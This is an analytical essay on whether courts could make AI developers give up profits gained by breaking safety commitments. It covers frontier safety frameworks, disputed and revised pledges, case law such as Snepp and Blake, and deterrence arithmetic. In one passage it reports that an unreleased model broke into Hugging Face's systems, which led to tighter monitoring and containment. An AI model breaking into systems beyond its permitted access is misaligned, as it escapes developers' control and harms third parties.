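# Profit disgorgement as a deterrent against AI developers breaking safety commitments

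## What AI developers promise about safety, and what breaking a promise can earn

Disgorgement is a court order to give up the net gain from a wrong. A court can order it even when nobody can prove a loss. Judges have long used it against trustees and company directors who profit from their position, and securities regulators seek it against fraudsters. It is unclear whether it would also deter the companies that build the most capable AI systems from breaking their public safety promises. Those promises can be expensive to keep, so a company may profit from breaking one. No known statute or court decision requires an AI developer to give up its profits for breaking a safety commitment as such, so most of the evidence has to come from other fields.

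A safety commitment is a developer's promise to do or not do something for safety, such as testing a model before release, whether or not the promise is legally binding.

### What developers have promised

Developers make their most detailed safety commitments in frontier safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle their most advanced ("frontier") models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, as Anthropic (2026) recounts in its post on the policy's third version. The original idea was the if-then commitment, in which a developer names a dangerous capability, tests for it, and promises a particular safeguard if a model has it.

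OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches the High level in biology, for example, if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. At the Critical level, it also promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that a model named Astra was its first to reach the Critical level, in cybersecurity.

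At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, the major US developers also promised world leaders that they would maintain and adhere to safety frameworks with tiered risk thresholds, according to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. California, New York and the European Union have since introduced rules that call for such frameworks, and some developers have responded by writing a second document. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework, which Gallagher judges significantly thinner than its voluntary policy. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet what it calls baseline legal requirements, and OpenAI (2026) said at the launch that practices going beyond the law would stay in its Preparedness Framework. The fuller promises therefore tend to be in the voluntary documents, and which of them are binding depends on the law of contract, consumer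 protection and corporate duty.

AI developers' broadest promises are their founding missions. OpenAI's is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do, benefits all of humanity. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter names a public purpose alongside profit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes the founding idea as a "Race to the Top", in which one careful company shows that responsible practices are possible and competition for staff and customers pushes the others to copy them. It is hard to prove that a company has broken its mission, because a mission has no deadline or test.

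A framework can be much more definite. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on its policy page on 2 December. In it, Anthropic promises, "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months." The report must set out the evidence on each model's capabilities, the safeguards in place, and Anthropic's reasons for thinking the benefits justify the remaining risk. Outsiders can check whether a report appeared on schedule, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) appeared in August.

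Other parts of the same policy are much harder to check. Anthropic must get at least one outside review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. But a model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it crosses a threshold for automating AI research. In November 2026, the company amended the prospectus for its planned share sale to state that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares that statement with a document dated one day earlier, in which Anthropic did not consider its newest released model to have met the threshold. Zinner points out that both can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's overall rate of progress. Anthropic still decides whether a model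 meets the threshold that can trigger outside review.

### Promises missed, disputed and dropped

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, supplies the plainest case. Gallagher, who writes about the findings of The Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to company safety policies, reports that xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 consisting largely of placeholders. The fuller version came in August, six months after the company's own deadline under the Seoul pledge. It contained a hard number: xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. The company's explanation was that it had designed the model for coding, so the threshold did not apply. Gallagher replies that the danger of losing control of a model is, if anything, greater when it acts on its own as a coding agent.

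The dispute over OpenAI's commitment concerns the wording of its safety framework. In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated High for cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, OpenAI announced at the start of its safety report that it was activating the safeguards associated with that rating, but conceded on page 29 that they might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI called the framework "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the wording unambiguous.

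The framework's text gives weak support to OpenAI's reading. Its description of the cybersecurity risk mentions long-range autonomy, but the line listing the required safeguards calls for protection against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment, whether or not a model has that autonomy. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy, so on that reading the duty to add a safeguard depended on a measurement the company could not reliably make.

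Anthropic's revision, effective 24 February 2026, is the most important of the three because the original promise was the strongest. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risks below acceptable levels. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, count a commitment to pause among the old policy's terms. Version 3.0 removed it. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer promises to follow the industry-wide list unilaterally. It keeps a narrower duty to delay, which applies if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then hold back as needed to make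 a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.

Anthropic said at the time that its tests had left it in a "zone of ambiguity" about whether models had crossed the thresholds, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to put in place without help from governments or the rest of the industry. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME magazine that it did not make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The new policy contains a longer version of Kaplan's argument, which is that if careful developers stop and careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace.

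Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, added a reason that matters for any enforcement scheme. The old rules created, in a phrase Gallagher quotes, "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic gave in to it. His *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* lists a substantial voluntary pause among things that were never a core goal. But one critic, replying to it on the forum LessWrong, recalled Anthropic employees insisting in almost every conversation that the policy was an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to.

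On 30 November 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped the pledge, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up. A developer may therefore do more than it has promised, but it can presumably also end such a pause whenever it likes, since the policy leaves these decisions to the company.

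### Revising a commitment and breaching one

A developer breaches a commitment when it acts against the text in force that day, whereas changing the text for the future is a revision. OpenAI, in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, and Anthropic both call their frameworks living documents. Under Anthropic's amendment rule, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must then publish the new version, with a record of the differences, no later than the day it takes effect.

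By that standard, the February 2026 rewrite was a revision. Anthropic announced it and explained that it was acting before its models reached the higher levels where the old promises would have been hardest to keep. Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*) regretted the result but argued that openly withdrawing a commitment shows more integrity than silently breaking it later. xAI's release of Grok Code Fast 1 looks like a breach, unless a threshold written for models in general had an unwritten exception for coding.

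Developers sometimes report their own small breaches. Anthropic (2026) records in its log of the policy's versions that it once finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month limit. The company explained that the delay had produced better tests, and it then lengthened the interval to six months.

Revisions made just as a promise starts to constrain a developer are harder to judge. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its "ASL-3" security standard so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, and that same month it activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. It logged the change and explained it, chiefly on the grounds that the relevant threats did not depend much on an employee stealing the model. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI's April 2025 revision stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation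 as a critical risk. By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework again, now that its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026). The timing could be innocent, since a company learns most about a threshold when it gets close to one. But a developer that amends its promise just before releasing a model may save as much money as one that breaks it, and a remedy for breach would not apply.

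### What a breach can earn

The first gain from breaking a safety commitment is avoiding the cost of the safety work. OpenAI describes such costs in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company tightened its controls after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It estimated that monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models, and said the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". These are the costs of monitoring and containment during development, and a test before release may cost far less.

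Time is usually worth more, because a developer that skips a safety delay can start selling earlier and win customers who would otherwise have gone to a rival. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the models it intended to deploy, and it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. He is a chief executive praising his own company, but his account fits what Karnofsky and Kaplan have described as insiders.

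A lead also attracts investment. Gallagher cites a July 2024 argument by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that the investors and computing suppliers who fund billion-dollar training runs will not tolerate safety commitments that cut into returns. They argue that even a developer that starts with good intentions therefore comes under pressure to act like any other profit-seeking firm. If they are right, the reward for an early release includes the money to train the next model. Nobody has shown how much investment a few weeks' lead brings in, and its effect would be hard to separate from everything else investors like about a company.

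### Remedies, and an example

A *remedy* is what a court orders in response to a wrong. *Deterrence* is the effect that the prospect of a remedy has on someone deciding whether to commit the wrong, so it depends on what that person expects to happen.

*Compensatory damages* cover the victim's loss, putting it where it would have been without the wrong. *Disgorgement* instead takes the wrongdoer's net gain, and its main form in English law is called an account of profits. With a *constructive trust*, the court declares that a particular asset held by the wrongdoer belongs to someone else in equity, the branch of law that developed to correct the harshness of the ordinary rules. The wrongdoer must hand over the asset and any growth in its value. A *civil penalty* is a punishment set by statute and paid to the state, and the amount need not depend on anyone's gain or loss. Under SB 53, California's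 law on frontier AI, the maximum is $1m per violation, which Gallagher thinks does little to deter companies as large as the frontier AI developers.

An invented case puts numbers on the problem. A lab has promised to run an eight-week test before it releases a new model. It skips the test and releases the model eight weeks early. The early release brings in $400m of revenue that the lab would not otherwise have had. Serving those customers costs $120m, and the lab saves the $20m that the test would have cost. Its gain is

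$400m − $120m + $20m = $300m.

A court might arrive at a different figure because of how the law measures profits. When the lab makes its decision, it estimates a 20% chance that someone will discover the breach, prove it and collect the money.

The revenue figure is reasonable. Gallagher (2026) put Anthropic's revenue at close to $20bn a year, or about $3bn every eight weeks. The $300m also leaves out any investment that the early release attracts.

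## What damages, disgorgement and constructive trusts each take from a wrongdoer

How much of the lab's $300m a court could take depends on which remedy the claimant can get. Damages, disgorgement and a constructive trust are available only to a claimant whose legal rights the lab violated. I assume for now that the lab's promise gave somebody such a right, though establishing that right may be the hardest part of a real case.

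### Damages

To get damages, a claimant has to prove a wrong, a loss it caused, and roughly how large the loss was. The court then orders the wrongdoer to pay the claimant that amount.

A claimant with no measurable loss gets almost nothing in damages. Lord Nicholls gave an example in the House of Lords' *Attorney General v. Blake and Another* (2000), the leading English decision on profits from a broken contract. Surrey County Council had sold land to a developer, which promised to build in line with an existing planning permission. The developer later obtained a second permission and built more houses. The council had lost no money, so the judge awarded it £2.

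English judges have sometimes taken a middle course and awarded the price that the claimant could reasonably have charged for releasing the defendant from its promise. In a 1974 case, a developer built houses that a covenant prohibited, without reducing the value of the neighbouring land. The judge set damages at 5% of the developer's expected profit. Lord Nicholls preferred that approach to the £2 award. At the same rate, the invented lab would pay $15m and keep $285m.

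Damages also depend on luck. If the lab skips its test and the model causes no harm, there is no loss to compensate, however reckless the release. If the model causes a disaster, the damages may be many times what the lab earned, but they are then difficult to collect. A claimant with a damages judgment against an insolvent company is an unsecured creditor, who shares with the other unsecured creditors whatever remains after the secured lenders are paid.

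### Disgorgement

American courts often consult the Restatement (Third) of Restitution and Unjust Enrichment, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Section 3 states the principle that nobody may profit from their own wrong. Under section 51, the claimant must show that the defendant interfered with the claimant's legally protected interests in a way the law recognises as a wrong, but the claimant need not show a loss. The court then works out how much of the defendant's profit came from the wrong and orders the defendant to pay that sum.

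A Kentucky case from 1936 shows how far disgorgement can depart from compensation. A man opened a cave to tourists, and about a third of it lay under a neighbour's land. The neighbour could not reach the cave from his own property and lost nothing when tourists walked through it. The court still ordered the man who had opened the cave to hand over a third of his profits.

Justice Gorsuch retold that case in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sripetch v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026). Ongkaruck Sripetch and his associates had run a penny-stock fraud, buying shares in tiny companies, talking up the price and selling. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked for more than $4.1m in disgorgement. Sripetch objected that the agency had not shown that any investor lost money.

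Sripetch's argument rested on *Liu v. SEC*, a 2020 decision in which the Court approved disgorgement in SEC cases but limited it. *Disgorgement & Destruction* (Roberts, 2026), an article on remedies against AI companies, reports that the SEC had been seeking $26m in gross profits. The Court held that the SEC could take only net profits, and that the money had to go to the victims instead of the Treasury, where the SEC had been sending it. On the invented figures, the first limit would stop a court from taking all of the lab's $400m in revenue, because serving the customers cost $120m. Sripetch relied on the second limit, arguing that if nobody had lost money, there were no victims to pay.

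On 4 June 2026 the Court unanimously rejected this. An investor can be a victim without losing money if the defendant violated the investor's legally protected interests. Sripetch had also pointed out that *Liu* described disgorgement as restoring the status quo. Gorsuch replied that when a wrong enriches one person without making another poorer, a court cannot put both back where they started. The court can either take the gain or let the wrongdoer keep it, and courts of equity have traditionally taken it.

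The ruling removes one obstacle to using disgorgement against a near miss, but others remain. The Court did not decide whether the SEC may seek disgorgement when returning the money to investors is not feasible. Shortly after *Liu*, Congress passed a law that names disgorgement as an SEC remedy for the first time, and the Court did not decide whether that law lets the government keep the money. Business groups had also warned that the SEC might use disgorgement for violations that invade no investor's rights, but the Court set that concern aside because Sripetch had not disputed the point. These open questions would matter a good deal for AI safety, where a skipped test may put the whole public at slight risk without wronging anyone in particular.

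Justice Thomas agreed with the result but wanted the Court to give defendants a jury in a future case. The Seventh Amendment preserves jury trial for the kinds of suit that common-law courts historically heard, but not for those heard by courts of equity. Thomas argues that SEC disgorgement now belongs in the first group because Congress listed it separately from "equitable relief" and gave the two different time limits. The traditional account of profits also required a wrongdoer to pay the person whose property it had used, whereas the SEC collects money in which it never had any interest.

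The federal appeals courts already disagree on the point. Cadigan, Shah and Skey read Thomas's opinion as an open invitation to bring the question to the Court in *Supreme Court Rejects Investor Loss Requirement for SEC Disgorgement*. Gorsuch may agree with Thomas. Baker and Erroll (2026) note in *Supreme Court Reaffirms Disgorgement in Sripetch, But Jury Question Looms* that Gorsuch, as a lower-court judge in 2016, co-wrote a memorandum proposing juries as the default in civil cases. A jury would probably make a claim against an AI developer slower and its outcome harder to predict, since jurors would have to follow evidence about both model testing and company accounts.

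If the defendant is insolvent, disgorgement has the same weakness as damages. Both are orders to pay money, so the claimant has to compete with the other unsecured creditors for payment.

### Constructive trusts and tracing

A constructive trust lets a claimant seek specific property from the defendant. Section 55 of the Restatement applies when the defendant has acquired identifiable property at the claimant's expense or in violation of the claimant's rights. The trust also covers anything the defendant later received in exchange for that property.

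Suppose a company director steals $10m and uses it to buy shares, which rise to $30m. An order to repay the $10m would leave the director $20m richer. A constructive trust over the shares takes all $30m, because the shares and their growth in value have belonged to the company in equity all along. If the shares had fallen to $4m, the company could ask for a money judgment instead.

To get the shares, the company has to trace its money into them, which means following the value through each exchange, from its own account to the director's, then to the broker and the shares. If the director spent the money on a holiday, there is no asset left to claim. Tracing is harder when the director's account also holds money that wasn't stolen. If the stolen $10m went into a mixed account whose balance later fell to $2m, the company can generally claim no more than $2m from the account, even if the director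 later added money from other sources.

An account of profits does not require tracing, as Thomas points out in *Sripetch*, and he adds that neither the SEC nor the victims of securities fraud can usually trace. Tracing would also be difficult against an AI lab, which receives payments from many customers into common accounts and spends heavily on computing and salaries. The $20m that the invented lab saved by skipping its test would be even harder to trace, because an expense that a company never incurred leaves no asset behind.

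The main advantage of a constructive trust is that it protects the claimant if the defendant becomes insolvent. The trust property belongs in equity to the claimant, so it cannot be used to pay the defendant's debts. The usual justification is that ordinary creditors accepted the risk that the debtor would fail, while the owner of misappropriated property did not.

Suppose the lab collapses with $1bn in assets, including shares worth $420m that it bought with the proceeds of the early release. It owes other creditors $3.7bn, all unsecured. A $300m disgorgement judgment brings the total debt to $4bn, so every creditor gets 25 cents on the dollar and the claimant collects $75m. If the claimant instead has a constructive trust over the shares, it takes all $420m, and the other creditors share the remaining $580m, or about 16 cents on the dollar.

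Putting the claimant ahead of other creditors is hard on them, and American law limits how far a constructive trust can do so. When a trust would give the claimant more than it lost, at the expense of innocent creditors, the Restatement generally limits the claimant to its loss. Some bankruptcy courts are also reluctant to recognise a constructive trust that no court had declared before the bankruptcy began. A claimant who has lost nothing therefore cannot count on being paid ahead of other creditors, even though such a claimant most needs a remedy based on gain.

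### A former spy skips a review

The closest precedent for a skipped safety check is a case about a book. Frank Snepp joined the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in 1968 and signed an agreement not to publish anything about the agency without its prior approval. After leaving, he published *Decent Interval*, about the CIA's activities in South Vietnam, without submitting the manuscript. The trial court found that he had deliberately misled officials into thinking he would submit it. By the time the government sued, he had received about $60,000 in advances.

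For the purposes of the case, the government conceded that the book contained no classified information. It argued that Snepp had to let the CIA check the book regardless of what it would have found. The trial court agreed and imposed a constructive trust on his profits. The appeals court removed the trust and left the government with token damages, and possible punitive damages if it could persuade a jury that Snepp had also committed a tort, such as deceit.

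In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court restored the trust by six votes to three, in an unsigned opinion and without hearing oral argument. The majority held that Snepp had broken a duty of trust as well as a contract, and it chose the remedy largely for deterrence. It reasoned that the harm from such a book could not be quantified and that token damages were "a hollow alternative, certain to deter no one." Punitive damages were speculative, and the government might have to reveal secrets in court to win them. A trust was "swift and sure," and the majority considered it fair to Snepp because it took only what he had gained from the breach.

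Justice Stevens, dissenting, disputed that last step. The CIA could have removed only classified material, and the book contained none, so the agency would have had to clear the same text if Snepp had submitted it. Stevens therefore thought that Snepp had gained nothing by skipping the review, and that the government would be unjustly enriched if it took his earnings from lawful writing. He also thought the promise to submit manuscripts was an ordinary contract term, not a duty of trust. If the aim was to punish Snepp and deter others, he wrote, punitive damages were the better tool, and the government had told the Court that they would be enough.

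Skipping a promised pre-release test resembles Snepp's breach. Both promises require a check before release, because the person who wants to release something is a poor judge of whether it is dangerous. In both cases a claimant can prove the breach without proving harm. The majority's worry about exposing secrets also applies, because a claimant trying to show what an untested model might have done could publicise a dangerous capability.

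Stevens's objection is weaker in the lab's case than in Snepp's. If the model would have passed its test, the lab would have released it eight weeks later, and the $300m is only what the lab gained by releasing it early. The objection would regain its force if a court took all the profits from the model, as the majority in *Snepp* did with the book. If the model would have failed, the lab could not have sold it in that form, and the gain from the breach might be much larger than $300m.

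The analogy is weaker when it comes to the promise itself. Snepp made his promise to a particular employer, in a signed agreement whose first sentence described his job as a position of trust. A safety framework is usually a public document that the developer who wrote it can amend. Snepp also evaded someone else's review, while a lab that skips an internal test evades only its own. A closer analogy would be a developer that signed a contract giving an outside evaluator access before release, then released the model without telling the evaluator.

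Later critics have mostly tried to justify the result with different reasoning. Roberts calls the decision essential but imperfectly reasoned, and complains that the Court did not explain how to trace the money or separate out any profits Snepp had earned rightfully. Roberts and the Restatement both prefer to treat the case as an opportunistic breach of contract. That would make the precedent more useful against AI developers, because a claimant would not have to show that the developer owed a duty of trust.

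### Profits from a broken contract

Contract law ordinarily lets a party that breaks its promise keep any profit left over after paying damages. Many economists and lawyers defend this as "efficient breach", because a company that still profits after fully compensating the other side has made somebody better off and nobody worse off. The argument assumes that damages cover the whole loss.

England made its exception in *Blake*, on facts much like Snepp's. George Blake, a British intelligence officer who spied for the Soviet Union, went to prison in 1961 and escaped to Moscow in 1966. He had promised in 1944 never to disclose official information in book form, but in 1990 he published an autobiography. By then, none of the information in it was confidential. His publisher had agreed to pay him £150,000, and the government sought the roughly £90,000 he had not yet received.

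The House of Lords voted four to one to award the Crown the profits from Blake's breach of contract. Lord Nicholls held that a court may order an account of profits for breach of contract in exceptional cases where the usual remedies are inadequate. The court should ask, among other things, whether the claimant had a legitimate interest in preventing the profitable activity. The Crown, Blake's former employer, had such an interest because no intelligence officer should have a financial incentive to break an undertaking not to disclose official information. Nicholls added that a breach does not qualify merely because it was cynical and deliberate.

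Whether a lab has to give up its profits could depend heavily on how its safety commitment is worded. The Court of Appeal had suggested taking the savings from "skimped" performance, in which a party does less than it promised. Nicholls thought ordinary damages could deal with that by refunding part of the price. A lab that promised to run an eight-week test and didn't has arguably skimped, but if nobody paid for the test, there is no price to refund. A promise not to release the model until it has passed the test looks more like Blake's promise. That might still not be enough, because Nicholls thought it too broad to order an account of profits whenever someone profits by doing what they promised not to do, and he relied on the special needs of the secret services. Lord Hobhouse, dissenting, thought the majority was really punishing a traitor and warned that extending the remedy to commercial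 contracts would be very disruptive.

Another difference is that the American trust attached to Snepp's profits themselves, while the English order gave the government a right to a sum of money but no ownership of what the publisher owed Blake. Nicholls called this "a different means to the same end", which is true if the defendant is solvent. If Blake had been bankrupt, the government would presumably have had to share the £90,000 with his other creditors.

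The American rule, section 39 of the Restatement, covers opportunistic breach. The breach must be deliberate and profitable, and damages must be inadequate to protect the other party. The last requirement is unusual because, as Roberts explains, most claims to a wrongdoer's profits under the Restatement no longer depend on whether ordinary remedies are adequate. A skipped safety test seems to meet this requirement, if the promise to test was a contract at all, because once the model is released, nobody can use damages to buy the test that should have been run before release.

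Under the Restatement, a breach is deliberate if the lab acted despite a known risk that it was violating the other party's rights, even if it did not set out to break its promise. A breach is not deliberate if the lab was careless or tried to perform and failed. A developer's own documents could establish whether it knew of the risk. For example, a claimant could cite OpenAI's admission that its safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex might not appear to meet its framework.

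The U.S. Supreme Court came closest to adopting section 39 in *Kansas v. Nebraska et al* (2015). The two states share the Republican River under a 1943 agreement, and Nebraska is upstream. In 2005 and 2006 Nebraska used about 17% more water than its share, which cost Kansas $3.7m. But water was worth much more on Nebraska's farms than on Kansas's, so Nebraska could take the extra water, pay for Kansas's loss and still profit. Justice Kagan called this "nearly a recipe for breach". The Court ordered Nebraska to pay the $3.7m plus $1.8m of its remaining gain.

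Nebraska argued that it had not broken the agreement on purpose. The Court found that the state had been reckless, and that this was enough to justify disgorgement. Nebraska had waited more than a year to change its water law. It then adopted a plan to cut pumping by 5%, with no evidence that this would suffice, and left enforcement to local boards made up mainly of farmers who irrigated. An AI developer could break a commitment in much the same way, by leaving safety tests to a product team with a launch date to meet and never checking whether the tests were adequate.

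The award was small compared with Nebraska's gain, which the official who heard the evidence had found was probably more than several times Kansas's loss. Even if the gain was only three times the loss, or $11.1m, Nebraska kept about half of it after paying $5.5m in total. Kansas had at one point suggested roughly $25m. The Court thought a modest sum would do because Nebraska had since reformed its system and stayed within its share. Partial disgorgement may be a sensible reminder to a state that has already changed its ways. It would do much less to deter a company deciding whether to break a promise for the first time, since the company can expect to keep part of the profit.

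The decision's reach is also uncertain. The Court stressed that it was enforcing an agreement between states that Congress had made federal law, and that its powers in such cases are broader than in a private dispute. Justice Thomas, dissenting from the award with two colleagues, wrote that section 39 "lacks support in the law" and that few courts had ever relied on it. He also objected that the $1.8m had no stated connection to Nebraska's profits, and Kagan admitted that the Court could not be sure why the official had picked that number.

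SCOTUSblog reported that Justice Scalia wrote separately to warn lawyers and judges against assuming that modern Restatements describe current law. Smith's *The Supreme Court's New Equity* describes disgorgement for breach of contract as quite controversial. An American claimant who relied on section 39 against an AI developer would have a respectable argument but could not be at all confident of winning.

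### The remedies applied to the invented lab

Suppose the claimant wins anyway, and the court accepts that the lab gained $300m. Suppose also that the lab is solvent, that it put the $280m it cleared from the early release into shares now worth $420m, and that the claimant can trace the money into those shares. The table shows what each remedy would take at three levels of provable harm.

| Provable harm | Damages | Disgorgement | Constructive trust |
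|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | A token sum | $300m | Shares worth $420m |
| $40m | $40m | $300m | Shares worth $420m |
| $5bn | $5bn | $300m | Shares worth $420m |

If no harm can be proved, damages leave the lab with nearly all of its $300m gain. If the harm is $40m, they leave it with $260m, so breaking the promise is still very profitable. Disgorgement reduces the gain to zero in both cases. If the harm is $5bn, damages cost the lab far more than it earned, while disgorgement alone would leave $4.7bn of harm uncompensated.

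A claimant cannot simply add these remedies together. English law has traditionally made the winner of a trade mark or patent case choose between recovering its own loss and taking the other side's profit. In *Kansas v. Nebraska*, the US Supreme Court awarded both damages and disgorgement, but counted only the gain above the loss towards disgorgement. On that method, if a wrongdoer gained $300m and caused $40m of harm, a full award would be $40m in damages and $260m in disgorgement.

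The figure in the constructive trust column depends heavily on what the lab did with the money. If it had left the $280m in a separate account, the trust would take all of it, plus any interest. If it had spent everything on electricity and salaries, the trust would probably take nothing, unless a court was willing to follow the money into the next model it helped to train. The disgorgement order would be for $300m in either case.

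## When taking the gain is enough to deter

A $300m disgorgement order would take everything the hypothetical lab gained from its breach. But the lab would lose the $300m only if someone discovered the breach, proved it and collected the money. The lab estimates a 20% chance that all three will happen, and it has to decide whether to skip the test before it knows whether they will.

### The expected payoff

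Economists usually analyse such decisions with a theory that Gary Becker first published in 1968. In *Crime and Punishment* (1974), a reprint of the original article, Becker assumes that people commit an offence if they expect more from it than from using their time and resources in other ways. On this view, offenders have much the same motives as everyone else but face different gains and losses. A government can therefore discourage them by making conviction more likely or punishment heavier.

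The simplest version of the theory treats the lab as caring only about its expected payoff, which is the average result if it could make the same choice many times. Call the gain G and the enforcement probability p. With probability 1 − p, the lab keeps G. With probability p, it hands G over and ends up with nothing. Its expected payoff is

(1 − p) × G + p × (G − G) = (1 − p)G.

For the invented lab, that comes to 80% of $300m, or $240m. The payoff is positive whenever p is below 1, whatever the size of the gain. Disgorgement cuts the expected payoff from the breach by a fifth, but the lab still does better by skipping the test.

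Robert Cooter and Bradley Freedman made this point in 1991 about trustees and others who manage someone else's property. Kelly (2022), in *On Disgorgement and Punitive Damages in Trust Law*, quotes their comparison with a thief, who has no reason to stop stealing if being caught only means returning the goods.

Huang (2016) points out in *The Equipoise Effect* that an accurate disgorgement order leaves the wrongdoer exactly as well off as if it had behaved, though judges and scholars often describe disgorgement as a severe deterrent. Even when enforcement is certain, a developer must therefore face some other loss for compliance to be the better choice.

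### The multiplier

If a court orders the lab to pay a sum S, the expected payment is p × S. To cancel the gain G, S has to be at least G/p. When p is 20%, the award has to be at least five times the gain, or $1.5bn.

Kelly uses the same 20% in an example about a trustee who gains $120 by renting trust property to himself. Ordinary disgorgement costs him $24 on average. An award of $600 raises the average to $120, and Kelly calls the additional $480 "punitive disgorgement". The equivalent addition for the lab is $1.2bn, plus a little more so that the breach loses money on average.

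The right multiplier is hard to set in practice because it depends on how likely enforcement seemed when the lab made its decision. A court sees only the breach that somebody caught and can infer little from it about how many others went unnoticed.

The larger obstacle is that courts of equity traditionally refused to punish. Kelly reports two explanations: their job was to give complete relief and no more, or punishment seemed out of place in a benign jurisdiction. The net-profit limit in *Liu v. SEC* also rules out a multiplier. Some American courts now award punitive damages against trustees, though practice varies. Mississippi, for example, allows them in its equity courts, but Delaware does not.

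Courts that do award punitive damages usually reserve them for "egregious" breaches, and Kelly thinks this is the wrong test. An ordinary breach needs a multiplier if it is hard to detect, and even an outrageous one needs none if everyone can see it. Cooter (1999), in *Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis*, gives the example of the *Exxon Valdez*, an oil tanker that ran aground. The company could not have expected to escape liability, because the whole world was sure to hear about the accident. A lab that causes a public disaster is in a similar position, but one that quietly skips a test might expect to get away with it.

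Legislators can authorise multiples that judges would not order on their own. American antitrust law provides for triple damages, and the federal racketeering statute allows a fine of up to twice the gross profits. But a fixed multiple exactly cancels out the expected gain at only one probability of enforcement. If the invented lab had to pay twice its $300m gain if caught, it would still expect to come out $180m ahead.

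Another approach is to raise p, the probability of enforcement. Cooter and Freedman argue that trust law does this by presuming disloyalty when a trustee deals with himself, so that the beneficiary does not have to prove it. If a court presumed a breach whenever a lab could not produce its test records, p might rise from 20% to 60%. The lab's expected payoff would fall to $120m, and the multiplier needed from five to about 1.7. Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, whom Kelly also discusses, were not persuaded that Cooter and Freedman's argument explains why trustees have to give up their profits.

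Raising the penalty is usually cheaper than catching more offenders. Becker said in a later lecture that a government can spend less on catching offenders if it raises the penalty enough to keep the expected penalty the same. But people who like risk respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the penalty. If the people running a lab like risk, a 20% chance of paying $1.5bn will deter them less than the certainty of paying $300m, even though the expected payment is the same.

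### Damages compared

Damages depend on the victim's loss, so their expected cost is p × H, where H is the harm. If the harm is certain to happen and the lab can pay for it, damages deter the breach only when pH is greater than G, which for the invented lab means harm above $1.5bn. At the three levels of harm in the earlier comparison of remedies (nothing, $40m and $5bn), the expected cost is nothing, $8m and $1bn, and only the last exceeds the lab's $300m gain.

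Whether a remedy deters too much or too little depends on which breaches are worth preventing. Economists usually count those that do more harm than good, where H is greater than G. The table applies that standard to the invented lab.

| Remedy | Expected cost to the lab | When it deters | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages | pH | Harm above $1.5bn | Too weak when harm is between $300m and $1.5bn |
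| Disgorgement | pG, or $60m | Never | Too weak whenever harm exceeds $300m |
| Damages multiplied by 1/p | H | Harm above $300m | Correct by this standard |
| Disgorgement multiplied by slightly more than 1/p | Slightly more than G | Always | Too strong when harm is below $300m |

Kelly shows that letting a claimant choose the larger of damages and disgorgement deters breach if enforcement is certain. Damages make the breach unprofitable when the harm exceeds the gain, and disgorgement removes the profit when it doesn't. When enforcement is uncertain, the choice adds very little to damages alone. The lab's expected cost is p times the larger of G and H, and since pG is always less than G, the lab still breaches unless the harm exceeds $1.5bn, the same threshold as for damages alone.

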